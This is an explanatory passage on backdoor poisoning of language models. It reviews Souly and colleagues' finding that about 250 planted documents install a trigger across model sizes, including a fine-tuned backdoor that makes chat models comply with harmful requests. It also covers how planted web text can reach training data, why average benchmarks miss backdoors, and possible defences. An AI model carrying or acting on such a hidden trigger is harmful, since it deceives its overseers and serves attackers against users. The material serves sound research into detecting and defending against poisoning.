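Experiments with language models have tested how many planted documents it takes to change a model's behavior. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025 by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, was the largest such study up to that time. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. Larger models got more text, as is usual. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, scattered at random.

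The planted documents were meant to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Here the behaviour was producing gibberish. The researchers measured it by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold drop, yet the effect was about the same. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

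Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model on text meant to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Planted examples had similar effects at shares between 0.1% and 5%, as long as the model had seen the same number of them. They also fine-tuned two chat models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

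The researchers didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the further training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might take more examples. The largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading systems, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation.

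An attacker must also get documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that only a small fraction of text planted on public web pages would end up there, but concludes that an attacker could still insert as many documents as Souly and colleagues used in their study.

### Does the number or the share matter?

Souly and colleagues conclude that researchers should analyse poisoning by the number of planted examples instead of their share. This seems to conflict with the theorems, where the share decides almost everything. But the share that matters in Kearns and Li's proof is local. The adversary succeeds when false examples of $v$ are as common as genuine ones, whatever the rest of the data looks like. If genuine examples of $v$ make up a share $p$ of the clean data, the planted fraction of everything the learner sees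 about $v$ is

$$\frac{\eta}{\eta + (1-\eta)\,p}.$$

If ordinary text never contains the trigger phrase, $p$ is zero and this fraction is 100% for every $\eta$ above zero. Adding clean text doesn't lower the fraction, because the new text contains no evidence about what should follow the trigger.

The formula gives a different answer for a phrase that people use. Suppose that one genuine document in 100,000 contains the phrase and an attacker plants 250 more. In a collection of 10 million documents, 100 genuine documents contain it, so the planted ones make up 71% of all documents with the phrase. In a collection of 10 billion, 100,000 genuine documents contain it, and the planted share falls to 0.25%. A fixed number of planted documents should therefore be enough for rare inputs but not for common ones. An experiment could test this by adding harmless uses of the trigger to the clean data.

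The data in the fine-tuning experiment fit this explanation. The clean data grew a hundredfold, but they were mainly harmless instructions, which have little bearing on how to answer a harmful request. The number of refusals of harmful requests always equaled the number of planted examples.

The comparison is limited because nobody has shown that language models learn as these theorems assume. It explains why adding clean text might not dilute a backdoor, but not why 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were not. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of successive training updates on planted text. They also note that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset some of the dilution.

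### Does average performance reveal the damage?

The share matters more directly for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text of which a known share $\varepsilon$ was corrupted, and compared each with a model trained in the same way on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law,

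$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $a$ wasn't a whole number and changed with the size of the model and the length of training. They used larger shares than studies of backdoors do, because they wanted to measure overall quality.

A fractional exponent is surprising because a smooth model would give $a = 2$. Clean training ends near a minimum of the loss, where small changes to the parameters barely change the loss. So if corruption shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, the loss rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$.

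Halder and colleagues show how rare but important examples can change this. In their simplified model, the learner limits the influence of extreme examples, which protects it from corrupted data but also discards useful information. Under the best compromise, the damage scales as a fractional power of the corrupted share, with an exponent that depends on how often extreme values occur and how much data there is. For one setting of the model, the exponent is 2/3 when data are limited and 3/2 when they are plentiful, so cutting the corrupted share by a factor of 100 cuts the damage by a factor of about 22 in the first case and 1000 in the second. Halder and colleagues offer the link to real language models only as a hypothesis.

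Under any of these exponents, an attack as small as Souly and colleagues' would barely change the average. Even if the exponent were 2/3 over the whole range, the damage from a share of 0.00016% would be about 340 times smaller than the damage from 1%. Their fine-tuned models also performed about as well on standard tests as models trained without planted examples, and they usually behaved normally when a prompt contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

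PAC guarantees have the same weakness, because they allow errors on rare inputs, such as those containing a backdoor's trigger. An ordinary user is very unlikely to type the trigger, but an attacker can choose the input. Testing on ordinary prompts therefore can't rule out a backdoor, however many are tested, unless some happen to contain the trigger.

Averages over outputs can also mislead. Panigrahi and colleagues note that a generator can have a low error rate even though most of the distinct strings it produces are wrong. Suppose it repeats one correct string 99 times, then outputs a false string it has never produced before, and continues this cycle forever with the same correct string. Only 1% of its outputs are false, but all except one of the distinct strings it produces are false.

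Defences therefore have to detect something other than a drop in average performance. Souly and colleagues suggest filtering the data before training, searching the finished model for hidden behaviours, and further training on clean text. Training many models on separate parts of the data and having them vote would give a firmer guarantee. To be sure of outvoting 250 planted documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, and all the models without a planted document would have to agree. But each model would learn from only about 0.2% of the text.
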